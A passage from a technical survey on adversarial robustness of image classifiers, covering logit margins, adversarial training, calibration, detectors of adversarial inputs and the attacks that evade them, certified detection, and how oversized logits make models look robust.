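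In practice, the model still misclassifies some training images under attack, and this limits the size of all the logits. Suppose a two-class model has a clean margin of 3 on 60% of its training images and 1 on the other 40%, and an attack lowers every margin by 2, to 1 and −1. Suppose also that training multiplies all the logits by a common factor. A larger factor lowers the loss on the 60% and raises it on the 40%. The average loss is lowest when confidence on the perturbed images equals accuracy on them, which is 60%, and this requires a factor of ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. The clean margins shrink to 1.22 and 0.41, so the average clean confidence is only 70%, although the model classifies every clean image correctly. If the model were trained on clean images alone, the loss would keep falling as the factor grew, and confidence would approach 100%.

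Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, give the same reason for the smaller leads they found in real networks. But the common factor doesn't change which images flip, so the part of the drop in confidence that it causes doesn't protect any of them. Protection requires a gentler slope relative to the margin.

An early adversarially trained network stayed confident in its mistakes. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on handwritten digits, giving equal weight to the loss on each clean image and on a copy perturbed by the fast gradient sign method. The error rate under that attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Average confidence in the remaining mistakes was 81.4%, compared with 97.6% for the ordinary network, although the two averages cover different images. Training on random noise instead barely lowered average confidence, to 97.3%. The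 adversarially trained network may have stayed confident because half of its loss still came from clean images, where a larger margin always lowers the loss.

### Smaller margins in a more robust network

In 2021, *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks* compared ResNet-18 networks trained normally with ones trained against ten-step PGD attacks with a budget of 8/255. The last column gives accuracy after two of AutoAttack's four attacks.

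| Images | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 94.5% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 74.0% | 41.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Standard | 76.1% | 0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial | 49.1% | 19.3% |

The adversarially trained networks had lower top logits and smaller logit margins. On CIFAR-10, their margins were most often near zero and seldom above 5. Yet within these networks, images with large margins were the most likely to withstand the attack.

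This looks like a contradiction only if one forgets the slope. The flip budget is roughly the margin divided by the $\ell_1$ norm of its gradient, and adversarial training changes both. Some made-up numbers:

| Network | Margin | Norm of the gradient | Flip budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10 | 2,000 | 1.3/255 |
| Adversarially trained | 3 | 50 | 15/255 |
| Adversarially trained | 1 | 50 | 5/255 |

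The difference in slope between the two networks affects distance to the boundary more than the difference in margin does. Within the robust network, the slopes are similar, so the image with the larger margin is further from the boundary. Ngnawé and colleagues measured this relationship, which is called margin consistency.

Shafahi and colleagues found that adversarial training on handwritten digits shrank the measured gradients far more than the margins. They also used the ratio of the two to predict accuracy under attack. For an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the prediction was 55.0%, and accuracy under real attacks was 55.6% to 56.2%. For the digits, the prediction was 56.7% but actual accuracy was about 95%, so a straight-line estimate is poor at the much larger budget of 0.3 used for them.

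The 2021 paper goes further and calls small margins a necessary condition for confident, robust answers. Their absolute size can't be necessary, because rescaling the logits changes every margin without changing the size of the perturbation needed to flip an image. The researchers' networks also developed large margins on training images late in training, while staying robust and keeping small margins on test images. Presumably the networks had by then begun to classify most training images correctly under attack, so larger logits reduced the loss on those images.

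### Shrinking the logits directly

If robust networks have small logits, training a network to keep its logits small might make it robust with less computation than adversarial training. Label smoothing encourages small logits by changing the training labels. It takes a share α of each label's weight from the correct class and spreads it evenly over all $K$ classes, so the correct class gets a target of $1 - \alpha + \alpha/K$ and every other class gets $\alpha/K$. With ten classes and α = 0.1, the targets are 91% and 1%. The loss is then lowest at a margin of ln 91, or about 4.5, and rises if the margin grows beyond that.

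Logit squeezing adds a term to the loss that penalizes large logits. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) introduced it on the guess that a related method had worked by discouraging overconfidence.

A network can satisfy both methods by scaling down its logits. This shrinks the margin and its gradient by the same factor, so the perturbation needed to flip the label stays the same size. Shafahi and colleagues found that label smoothing alone made a digit classifier slightly less robust, because the margin shrank by a larger factor than its gradient. They reported much better results after adding Gaussian noise to the training images. On CIFAR-10, their networks kept about 50% accuracy under iterative attacks, compared with about 47% for adversarial training.

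There is good reason to distrust such figures. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018), Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues had already trained networks with logit squeezing and noise, then attacked them with progressively stronger versions of PGD, using perturbation budgets of 0.3 for MNIST and 16/255 for CIFAR-10.

| Network | Usual PGD settings | Larger and more steps | The same, with many random starts |
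|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| CIFAR-10, logit squeezing | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 16.0% | 7.6% | 6.7% |

On CIFAR-10, the squeezed network looked more robust than the adversarially trained one until the attack improved. Its loss had many small peaks around each image, where gradient-following attacks get stuck. One of Shafahi and colleagues' digit networks had the same nominal penalty and noise level as Mosbach and colleagues' MNIST network. It kept 72.4% accuracy under 40 steps of PGD, close to the 70.6% for Mosbach and colleagues' network that later fell to 5.0%. Mosbach and colleagues did not test Shafahi and colleagues' other settings, so the results for those are doubtful but not refuted.

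Penalties on the logits may still be useful when added to adversarial training. *Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) found that they can improve its robustness. Some forms of adversarial training can also make a model seem more robust than it is by scaling its logits badly, according to *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024).

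### What the order of the wrong classes adds

Adversarial training also changes which images a network is confident about, whereas simply shrinking the logits would hardly do so. The 2021 study ranked the CIFAR-10 test images of each class by confidence and found that 11.8% of images moved by more than half the length of the list between a standard and a robust network, compared with only 1.1% between two robust networks.

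The researchers used distillation to find out which part of the output matters. Distillation trains a "student" network to reproduce a "teacher" network's outputs. The teacher was an adversarially trained ResNet-18. The student had the same design and was trained only on clean images, yet it gained much of the teacher's robustness. The researchers then altered the logits that the student had to match.

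| What the student had to match | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| All the robust teacher's logits | 75.2% | 30.4% |
| The top class and its logit, with the other logits shuffled | 77.6% | 13.3% |
| The same, with the teacher's wrong answers corrected | 92.1% | 0.1% |
| The robust teacher's logits, placed in a standard teacher's class order | 87.9% | 0.0% |

The two students with no robustness had learned from logits of the same modest size as the other students had. Learning how confident to be about each image was therefore not enough to make a student robust. Keeping the top three logits in place preserved almost 80% of the robustness that a student could acquire, and preserving 99% required keeping the top seven of ten.

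The correction experiment is the most surprising, because correcting the teacher's mistakes removed the student's robustness. The teacher had mislabelled 19.6% of the training images. A cat that a robust network classifies as a dog probably resembles a dog in some way that survives an attack, and the wrong label conveys that resemblance to the student. In support of this explanation, the researchers found that images with similar logits in a robust network tend to share colours and shapes.

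The shuffling experiments are better evidence that the losing classes matter than the test that swaps in a standard teacher's class order. A standard network labels nearly all its training images correctly, so the swap removes the mistakes as well as rearranging the losing classes.

The student's robustness also depended on how long the teacher had trained. A teacher from the end of training was still robust, but its student had almost no robustness. By then the teacher's margins on the training images were large, and its outputs presumably contained fewer informative mistakes.

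### Whether robust networks are better calibrated

Lower confidence can improve or worsen calibration. In *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022) compared 71 robust networks with standard networks of the same architectures, which they trained without adversarial examples. The robust networks were consistently less confident in their wrong answers. Under PGD attacks, the standard CIFAR networks were more confident when wrong than when right.

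Their calibration figures are harder to accept. They report an average expected calibration error on clean CIFAR-10 images of 0.67 for standard networks and 0.19 for robust ones. The gap between confidence and accuracy in a bin cannot exceed the bin's error rate plus the difference between 100% and its average confidence. A network that is right 95% of the time with an average confidence of at least 95% therefore cannot have a calibration error above 0.10. The paper's formula raises each gap to a power before averaging, and a high power gives most of the weight to the largest gaps, which may explain the 0.67.

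*RobustBench* (2020), a public benchmark of robust models, reports contrary results. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the expected calibration error was 4% for a standard network and averaged 21% for networks trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks. Most of the robust networks were underconfident, like the example model that was right every time with 70% confidence. The best temperature for them was below 1, which raises confidence, and using it removed much, but not all, of the difference from the standard network. The only overconfident robust network was Ding and colleagues', which was also an exception to margin consistency.

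The two papers agree more than they appear to from their numbers, because overconfidence in mistakes and calibration are different measures. A network that is always 70% confident and right 90% of the time is less overconfident in its mistakes than one that is always 99% confident and right 95% of the time, but it is much worse calibrated. Grabinski and colleagues themselves say that robust networks are not always better calibrated on clean images.

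In newer measurements, adversarial training had little effect on calibration. Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested 326 ImageNet models, including 11 adversarially trained ones with standard counterparts. Adversarial training lowered average accuracy from 82% to 74% and raised a combined calibration error from 0.0056 to 0.0068, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Across all the models, robustness and calibration were not significantly correlated. The calibration values average two different measures, so they can't be compared with *RobustBench*'s percentages.

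Training can also target calibration under attack specifically. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) reports that its method for tuning CLIP to resist attacks had both the highest robust accuracy and a lower calibration error than competing methods under AutoAttack with a budget of 2/255.

### Training with unusually high or low confidence

Researchers have also begun to use confidence to choose or build training images. They use the name "inverse adversarial" for two nearly opposite methods. In one, Cheng, Modi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack*, search for images on which the network is underconfident and train on them to correct the underconfidence. They combine this with ordinary adversarial training, which addresses overconfidence.

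Dong, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2022), in *The Enemy of My Enemy is My Friend*, instead perturb a copy of an image to make its correct class more probable. Many forms of adversarial training pull the network's output for an attacked image towards its output for the clean one, which can do harm if the network misclassifies the clean one. Dong and colleagues pull the output for the attacked image towards the output for the copy with the more probable correct class.

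That confidence can have a poor basis. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, found that stronger perturbations of this kind shifted the network's attention from the object to the background. Removing the background lowered accuracy for many ImageNet classes, though it left others unchanged or better, so their method subtracts only part of the background's contribution. It computes the logits for the background alone, subtracts a share of them from the high-confidence logits, and uses the result as a target. A small network sets the share for each image.

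On CIFAR-10, the resulting network classified 85.9% of clean images correctly and 54.6% under AutoAttack. An earlier version that always subtracted the whole background reached 53.1%, and one that used a single share per class reached 53.7%. The gains are real but small, and the explanation for them is less certain. The method treats a background as helpful whenever the full image gives the correct class a higher probability than the background alone does. This will usually be true of a useless background too, because the object only has to raise that probability.

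### Teaching a network to become unsure

Ordinary adversarial training teaches a network to predict the original label everywhere within the perturbation budget ε. In *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) instead trained networks to lose confidence as an image moves in the direction of an attack. Their simplest objection to the ordinary method involves two training points from different classes that are exactly ε apart. An attacker can turn either point into the other, so the network is trained to give the same image two different labels, and at best it gets the rarer point wrong.

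Their method leaves half of each batch clean. For the other half, it searches for the perturbation δ that gives any wrong class the most confidence, and then trains the network towards a mixture of the correct label and an even spread over all the classes. The correct label's share of the mixture is

$$\lambda = \left(1 - \min\left(1, \frac{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty}{\varepsilon}\right)\right)^{10}$$

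With ten classes, the target probability of the correct class is 100% at the clean image, 41% at a tenth of the budget and almost exactly 10% from half the budget onwards. The hope is that the network also stays unsure beyond the budget, because giving every class equal probability is a more sensible response to a strange image than being certain it shows a cat.

At test time, the system rejects any image that the network classifies with confidence below a threshold. The threshold is set to reject at most 1% of correctly classified clean images. Every row of the table except the first gives error rates under this rule. SVHN contains photos of house numbers. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that balances accuracy on clean images against agreement between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images.

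| Test | SVHN, adversarial training | SVHN, confidence-calibrated | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | CIFAR-10, confidence-calibrated | CIFAR-10, TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images, no rejection | 3.4% | 2.9% | 16.6% | 10.1% | 15.2% |
| $\ell_\infty$ attack, 0.03 (as in training) | 56.0% | 39.1% | 62.7% | 68.4% | 43.5% |
| $\ell_\infty$ attack, 0.06 | 88.4% | 53.1% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 81.0% |
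| $\ell_2$ attack, 2 | 99.4% | 29.0% | 98.4% | 52.2% | 70.9% |

The method kept more of the clean accuracy and did much better against $\ell_2$ attacks, which were not used in training. On CIFAR-10, it did poorly against the $\ell_\infty$ attack used in training. TRADES did better with the advantage of a network about ten times as large, but ordinary adversarial training also did slightly better. Doubling the budget made the rejection rule fail almost completely.

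The errors may also be underestimates. Stutz and colleagues ran seven kinds of attack with 84 starts in total and counted the worst result for each image. On SVHN, the most effective single run produced an error of 23.6% on their network, and all the runs together produced 39.1%. For adversarial training, the figures were 52.1% and 56.0%. They interpret the larger gap for their network as a sign that it is harder to attack. But a more thorough search could raise the 39.1% further, since the squeezed networks also seemed robust until they were attacked from many random starts.

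Rejection also changes what counts as an error. If the system refuses to classify an attacked image, that counts as a success for the defence, even if the network would have classified the image correctly without the attack. But a rejection can also be enough for an attacker who only wants a camera to ignore an object.

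## Detecting adversarial inputs from the output probabilities

Stutz and colleagues had to retrain a network before low confidence became a useful sign of an attack. Most detectors instead work with an already trained network. They compute a score from its outputs, or from how those outputs change when the image is altered further, and reject any image whose score is on the wrong side of a threshold.

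### Why low confidence is a poor warning

The simplest score is the confidence. In 2016, Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed thresholding it to catch misclassified images and images unlike the training data. It works well for ordinary mistakes. In Kalita and Singh's tests of 14 publicly released CIFAR-10 networks, a correctly classified clean image had higher confidence than a misclassified one 92% of the time.

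Attacks reverse this pattern. On the same 14 networks, the AUROC for confidence under PGD fell from 0.370 at a budget of 2/255 to 0.023 at 8/255. Kalita and Singh tested each network on three random samples of images, making 42 runs, and attacked 500 images per run with ten steps of PGD. Because the attacked images were usually the more confident ones, a rule that rejected low-confidence images would mostly reject clean images and let the attacked ones through.

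Reversing the rule to reject high confidence would give an AUROC of 0.977 at 8/255, which is better than any other detector in the study. But this works only because PGD keeps raising the loss after the prediction flips. Aigrain and Detyniecki tested confidence against several attacks on another CIFAR-10 network:

| Attack | AUROC, rejecting low confidence | AUROC, rejecting high confidence | AUROC, small network reading all the logits |
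|---|---|---|---|
| An early relative of PGD | 0.144 | 0.856 | 0.979 |
| Fast gradient sign method | 0.895 | 0.105 | 0.944 |
| DeepFool | 0.950 | 0.050 | 0.890 |

DeepFool stops just past the boundary, and its images had an average confidence of 54.0%. The reversed rule would miss nearly all of them. Rejecting both very high and very low confidence would not solve the problem either, because the Carlini-Wagner objective lets an attacker choose how far the wrong class leads the others, and so produce an image with ordinary confidence.

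The last column shows that the full list of logits contains more information than the confidence. However, Aigrain and Detyniecki trained the small network on examples of all three attacks, so its results don't show how well it would detect an unfamiliar one. Kalita and Singh also tried the energy score, the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits. It keeps the overall level of the logits, which the softmax discards, but its AUROC was within 0.004 of the confidence score's at every budget.

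### Testing the image again

Measuring how a classifier's output responds to a second, harmless change to an image can reveal an attack that is not apparent from the confidence alone. Kalita and Singh applied their six mild changes, such as slight blur and JPEG compression, to each image and computed several scores. The table gives the AUROC for separating clean from attacked images.

| Score | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
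|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.370 | 0.105 | 0.023 |
| Share of altered copies that keep the label | 0.761 | 0.774 | 0.709 |
| Consistency score (labels and confidence) | 0.829 | 0.800 | 0.726 |
| Consistency score using random noise only | 0.583 | 0.224 | 0.061 |
| Movement of the internal features | 0.914 | 0.936 | 0.888 |
| Distance of the features from those of normal images | 0.723 | 0.800 | 0.875 |

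The consistency score, which combines label stability with the change in confidence, detected adversarial inputs better than confidence did in all 42 runs at every budget, as Kalita and Singh had predicted before running the experiment. The attack tunes its perturbation to the exact pixel values of one image, and smoothing removes part of that pattern. Slightly blurring a clean image of a dog removes little of the evidence for "dog", but it may remove much of that evidence from an image of a cat that an attack has caused the classifier to label "dog".

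The noise-only row shows that the second change has to undo some of the perturbation. At the larger budgets, noise with a standard deviation of about 2.6/255 was too faint to disturb the wrong class's large lead, so the attacked images seemed more stable than the clean ones. The full consistency score also got worse as the budget grew, presumably because the wrong class's lead more often survived all six changes.

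The score that worked best measures how far the internal features in the layer before the logits move under the same six changes. This is probably because these features can move a long way without changing the label, and the softmax doesn't flatten their movement when one class has almost all the probability. The share of copies that keep the label can take only seven values, from none to six out of six, so many clean and attacked images get the same score.

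Retesting has little value when the confidence is not misleading. On clean images, the consistency score was slightly worse than confidence at finding the same networks' mistakes (AUROC 0.904 vs. 0.920). By the flip inequality, the only information retesting can add to the margin is how far the logits move. Kalita and Singh found that among clean images with similar margins, the logits moved about as far for wrong predictions as for right ones. The extra tests also took 8 to 15 times as much computing time.

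### What evasion costs the attacker

An attacker who knows how a detector works can usually defeat it by searching for an image that is misclassified and also gets a normal score from the detector. Kalita and Singh tested this on four of the networks with an attack that rewarded both a wrong prediction and stability under the six changes. They varied the weight on stability:

| Budget | Weight on stability | Attacks that changed the prediction | AUROC of the consistency score |
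|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0 | 98% | 0.81 |
| 4/255 | 1 | 70% | 0.67 |
| 4/255 | 5 | 6% | 0.09 |
| 8/255 | 0 | 100% | 0.76 |
| 8/255 | 1 | 86% | 0.67 |
| 8/255 | 5 | 9% | 0.05 |

With the largest weight, the attacked images were more stable than clean ones, but very few of them fooled the classifier. The AUROC covers every attacked image, including those the network still classified correctly, so the values of 0.09 and 0.05 mostly reflect failed attacks. The rows with a weight of 1 are more worrying for a defender because, at 8/255, 86% of attacks still succeeded while the detector's AUROC fell to 0.67.

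The trade-off may reflect a weakness of this particular attack, which used a single objective and 20 steps. Kalita and Singh don't claim that the networks would resist a stronger attack. They also didn't run this one against the feature-movement score, so the values of 0.89 to 0.94 in the earlier table apply only to attackers who ignore the detector.

### The noise test and the replies that broke it

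Past failures are a good reason to be cautious about detectors. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten recent detection methods. Many of these methods missed adversarial examples even when the attack wasn't designed to evade them. Carlini and Wagner concluded that researchers had been wrong to believe these examples had certain intrinsic properties.

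Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, then proposed a statistical test that needs only the logits. It adds random noise η to many copies of an image and measures how much each other class $c$ gains on the predicted class $\hat y$:

$$g_c = \mathbb{E}_\eta\left[z_c(x+\eta) - z_{\hat y}(x+\eta)\right] - \left(z_c(x) - z_{\hat y}(x)\right)$$

Some pairs of classes are easier to confuse than others, so the test standardises each class's gain by subtracting the mean gain for clean images with the same pair of classes and dividing by the standard deviation of those gains. It flags the image if any class's standardised gain exceeds that class's threshold, and corrects the label to the class whose gain exceeds its threshold by the most.

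Suppose an attacked photo of a cat has logits of 9 for "dog", 4 for "cat" and 4 for "fox", and these average 8, 6 and 4 when noise is added to the photo. Relative to the "dog" logit, the "cat" logit has gained 3 and the "fox" logit has gained 1. If both gains have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5 for clean dog photos, the standardised gains are 5 for "cat" and 1 for "fox". The test would flag the image and correct it to "cat", although "dog" still has the highest average logit under noise.

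On CIFAR-10, with a PGD budget of 8/255, the test detected 99.1% of attacked images for the best network and wrongly flagged 0.2% of clean ones. To correct the labels, it used a second classifier trained on these gains, which was right for 92.7% of attacked images. On five ImageNet networks, with a budget of 2/255, the test detected at least 99.6% of attacked images and wrongly flagged at most 1.9% of clean ones.

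Roth and colleagues could detect attacked images from the direction in which noise moved the logits, which was usually back towards the correct class. They also ruled out closeness to a decision boundary as an explanation for these results, because the attacked images were on average farther from the nearest boundary, at an $\ell_2$ distance of 0.37 compared with 0.27 for clean images.

They also tested the defence against an attacker who knew about it and searched for perturbations that worked well on average under the same noise. The detection rate fell to between 71% and 81%, with false alarms on 3% to 5% of clean images. This seemed to show that the test still worked against an attacker who knew about it.

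Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, replied that this was the wrong attack. Their own attack altered an image until its logits, both with and without noise, resembled the average logits of genuine images in the target class. They compared the attacks on a CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 8/255. The table shows how many attacked images each detector caught at one noise level, with a threshold that flagged 5% of clean images.

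| Attack | Noise test | Small network trained on the same logits |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary targeted attack | 99.9% | 100% |
| Attack averaged over noisy copies | 48.8% | 93.5% |
| Attack that imitates genuine logits | 2.2% | 1.6% |

Flagging 5% of all images at random would have caught more of the imitations than either detector did. Evading detection barely reduced the attacks' success here, since every attack in the comparison still fooled the classifier more than 99% of the time. The steep penalty for evasion that Kalita and Singh measured therefore does not always occur.

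Hosseini and colleagues retrained the detector on the imitation attacks, and it then caught 62.7% of them, but a new attack aimed at the retrained version cut this to 1.7%. A detector that they trained repeatedly against such attacks ended up catching 2.9%. They concluded that the logits of clean and attacked images are not fundamentally distinguishable. They tested one network and one dataset, which can't establish this for every possible detector, but the experiment shows that an attacker can remove the sensitivity to noise that common attacks produce as a side effect.

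*Beware the Black-Box* (2020) describes another attack that exposed flaws in the noise test. According to the paper, the attack's designers think the test is based on the common misconception that a test built for certain adversarial examples will work for all of them.

### Why detection is nearly as hard as robust classification

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detecting adversarially altered images is equivalent to classifying them correctly, if one halves the perturbation budget for classification and ignores computing time.

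In the proof, to be robust on an image at budget ε, a detector must label the clean image correctly and either reject or correctly label every image within ε of it. Rejecting the clean image counts as an error, so a detector can't succeed by rejecting everything.

Anyone with such a detector could build a classifier that never rejects an image and withstands attacks of size ε/2. If the detector labels the attacked image, the classifier uses that label. If the detector rejects it, the classifier searches within ε/2 of it for an image that the detector accepts, and uses that image's label. The search always succeeds because the original image is within ε/2 and the detector accepts it. Any image the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, so the detector labels it correctly. A robust detector at 8/255 thus gives an equally robust classifier at 4/255.

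Conversely, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be used to build a detector that is robust at ε. The detector rejects an image if the classifier assigns a different class to any image within ε/2 of it. However, the detector's accuracy on clean images may drop to the classifier's robust accuracy.

Neither construction is practical, because searching every nearby image is intractable for a deep network. The equivalence would therefore be uninformative if unlimited computing power made robust classification easy. Tramèr argues that it probably doesn't, because the evidence suggests that a lack of training data limits robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does, and the construction needs no extra data. This argument is a judgement about current methods and isn't part of the proof. The proof requires a distance measure that obeys the triangle inequality, which excludes attacks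 defined by the size of an altered patch.

The theorem gives a way to check whether a detector's published results are plausible. A detector's error under attack is at most the sum of its false alarm rate, its miss rate and the classifier's ordinary error rate. For a CIFAR-10 detector by Raghuram and co-authors, the published rates were 20%, 19% and 5% at an $\ell_2$ budget of 4, which amounts to robustness on at least 56% of images. By the theorem, that would imply a classifier with 56% robust accuracy at a budget of 2, but the best known classifier had only 10%. An AUROC alone isn't enough for this check, because it doesn't give the error rates at any one threshold.

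Tramèr applied the check to 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known at the time. One was an early detector by Hendrycks and Gimpel, whose ImageNet results implied a classifier with at least 76% robust accuracy, when the best one known had 30%. The main reason was that most of the detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks that weren't designed to evade them.

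A detector can pass the check and still not work. The imitation attack defeated Roth and colleagues' noise test, even though the test was one of the two that passed. Its claim was at least 66% at 8/255, compared with 79% for the best classifier at 4/255.

Results for detectors with mathematical guarantees closely match the theorem. Tramèr cites a certified detector that is provably robust on 37% of CIFAR-10 images at a perturbation size of 8/255, and a certified classifier that is provably robust on 39% at 4/255.

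### Guarantees that come from the margin

A guarantee that covers every attack within a budget would end the cycle of detectors and replies. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, derive one from the logit margin. Suppose a perturbation of $\ell_2$ length at most ε flips image $x$ and produces $x'$. The original class has to lose its lead, and the new class has to build one. The change in the logits must therefore cover both margins:

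$$\gamma(x) + \gamma(x') \le \sqrt{2}\, L\, \varepsilon$$

where $L$ is the Lipschitz constant. The detector sees only $x'$, but $\gamma(x)$ is never negative, so $\gamma(x')$ cannot exceed $\sqrt{2} L \varepsilon$. Rejecting every image whose margin is at or below that value catches every successful attack within the budget, including attacks designed to evade it.

The rule is useful only if $L$ is small and known. In an ordinary network, $L is huge, so an attack can produce a very large margin, which is consistent with the finding that attacked images often have larger margins than clean ones. A threshold high enough to catch every attack would therefore reject almost every clean image too.

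Zhang and colleagues therefore tested the fully certified rule on SortNet, a network designed so that $L$ is 1. For ordinary networks, they replaced $L$ with an estimate for each image. The defender attacks the incoming image $z$ within the same budget to get a second image $z'$, and compares the predicted class's lead over its strongest rival in the two images, $q(z)$ and $q(z')$. The simpler of their two approximate detectors uses

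$$L' = \frac{q(z) - q(z')}{\sqrt{2}\,\varepsilon}, \qquad \text{and rejects } z \text{ if} \qquad q(z) + q(z') \le \sqrt{2}\, L' \varepsilon$$

Substituting the estimate into the rule cancels $q(z)$ and leaves $q(z') \le 0$. The detector thus rejects an image exactly when the defender's own attack can flip it. This makes sense, because a successfully attacked image always has a differently classified image within ε, namely the original. But many clean images are also that close to a boundary, and the detector rejects them too. The table shows the share of clean CIFAR-10 images rejected:

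| $\ell_2$ budget | Same budget spread evenly over all pixel values | SortNet, certified rule | Ordinary VGG-16, approximate rule | Adversarially trained VGG-16, approximate rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5/255 | 10.5% | 29.5% | 7.0% |
| 0.3 | 1.4/255 | 31.5% | 74.8% | 18.0% |
| 0.5 | 2.3/255 | 58.5% | 92.7% | 29.8% |

The certified rule caught every successful attack, as guaranteed. The approximate rule caught all of them on the ordinary network and 95% to 98% on the adversarially trained one. Rejecting 10.5% of clean images is a lot for protection against changes of half a grey level, and at a budget of 1.0 the certified rule rejected 95% of them. Adversarial training helps because it moves the decision boundary further from clean images.

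The detectors did better on ImageNet, although the same $\ell_2$ budget allows much smaller changes per pixel value there. At a budget of 0.1 on a vision transformer, the second approximate detector, which also uses a nearby point with a larger margin, caught every attack and rejected 3.6% of clean images. On CIFAR-10, it caught every $\ell_\infty$ attack at a budget of 2/255 but rejected 90.5% of clean images.

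The formal guarantee covers only some of the attacks that the approximate detectors catch. It applies to an attack if the estimate $L'$ is at least as large as a value that depends on the original clean image. A defender who has only the altered image can't check this condition, though researchers can in a test. On ImageNet, the second detector's guarantee covered 63% to 80% of ordinary attacks, but only 12% to 33% when the attacker knew about the detector and made the wrong class's margin as large as possible. A more thorough search by the defender raised the lower coverage to 93% to 96%, but took more computing time and caused more false alarms.

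The detectors had no guarantee against these attacks but still rejected most of them, and at most 2.8% of the ImageNet images both fooled the classifier and got past the detector. But that attacker didn't directly target the defender's ten-step search. If the search misses a flip that exists, the simpler detector accepts the image.

*Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, 2026) seeks a guarantee based on geometry instead of the margin. Its detector rounds each pixel value up or down to a prime number, using secret bits to choose the direction. It then compares the image's neighbours in this rounded form with its neighbours in the network's feature space, where an attack should move it towards the wrong class. The bounds hold with a stated probability, under assumptions about how much the features vary and how far apart the primes are. The defender must also keep the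 rounding bits secret, whereas the certified margin rule holds even against an attacker who knows everything about it.

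## How the scale of the logits can make a model look robust

Measured robust accuracy is too high if the attack missed flips that exist within the budget. PGD with the cross-entropy loss, the most common attack, can miss nearly all of them when a model's logits are very large. Scaling up the logits doesn't move the decision boundary, so the model only looks more robust.

### How large logits erase the gradient

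PGD follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, which is the weighted sum of the logits' gradients that Croce and Hein give:

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{j \neq y} p_j\, \nabla_x z_j - (1 - p_y)\,\nabla_x z_y$$

As the true-class probability $p_y$ approaches 1, every weight in this sum approaches zero. PGD uses only the signs of the gradient, so the small weights don't weaken the attack until the computer rounds the gradient to zero.

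Take the two-class linear model with 3,072 inputs and a clean margin of 4, and multiply its logits by a constant:

| Logits multiplied by | True-class margin | True-class probability, 32-bit | Wrong-class probability, 32-bit | Flip budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 6.6/255 |
| 10 | 40 | exactly 1 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 6.6/255 |
| 30 | 120 | exactly 1 | exactly 0 | 6.6/255 |

All three versions make the same decision on every image. At a margin of 40, a program that computes the gradient from $1 - p_y$ gets exactly zero for every pixel. The sign of zero is zero, so PGD leaves the image where it started. With a budget of 8/255, the worst change would flip this image in all three versions, but the second and third would look robust under PGD.

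Some programs compute the wrong class's probability separately, and a 32-bit number can represent 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. The correct class's term in the gradient still rounds to zero, but the wrong class's term stays nonzero, and PGD can use its signs to raise the wrong logit. The wrong class's term also rounds to zero once the margin exceeds about 104, or about 17 in 16-bit arithmetic.

*Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the problem depends on the stage of the attack. It can affect an untargeted attack before the flip, when the main weight is $1 - p_y$. It can affect a targeted attack that minimises $-\log p_t$ only after the attack succeeds, when the main weight is $1 - p_t$. Before then, if the model is confident in the correct class, the weight is close to −1 on the target's logit and close to 1 on the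 leading logit. A targeted attack can therefore find flips that an untargeted one misses, provided the software computes $\log p_t$ directly from the logits.

### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation, which Papernot and colleagues proposed in 2015, was an early defence that produced this effect. The developer trains one network with a high softmax temperature $T$, then trains a second network at the same temperature to reproduce the first one's probabilities. The developer then uses the second network at a temperature of 1.

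If the logits are divided by $T$ during training, the network must learn logits $T$ times as large to reach a given confidence. With $T = 20$ and two classes, a margin of 80 gives 98.2% confidence during training. When the network is used, the logits are no longer divided by $T$, so the same margin gives a probability that rounds to 1.

Carlini and Wagner traced the failure of earlier attacks on distilled networks to this change of scale. The gradient was usually so small that it became zero in 32-bit arithmetic. An attack using the L-BFGS optimiser then stopped without making progress, and DeepFool failed for the same reason. Dividing the logits by $T$ again before the softmax would have fixed the L-BFGS attack. Their own attack, whose objective uses the logits directly, succeeded on distilled networks 100% of the time.

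Another attack already used the logits, but it chose which pixels to change based on their effects on all the classes. Small variations in the enlarged logits of very improbable classes could stop it from changing any pixels. An attack that uses logits can therefore still fail if it depends on their size.

### Testing one network at four scales

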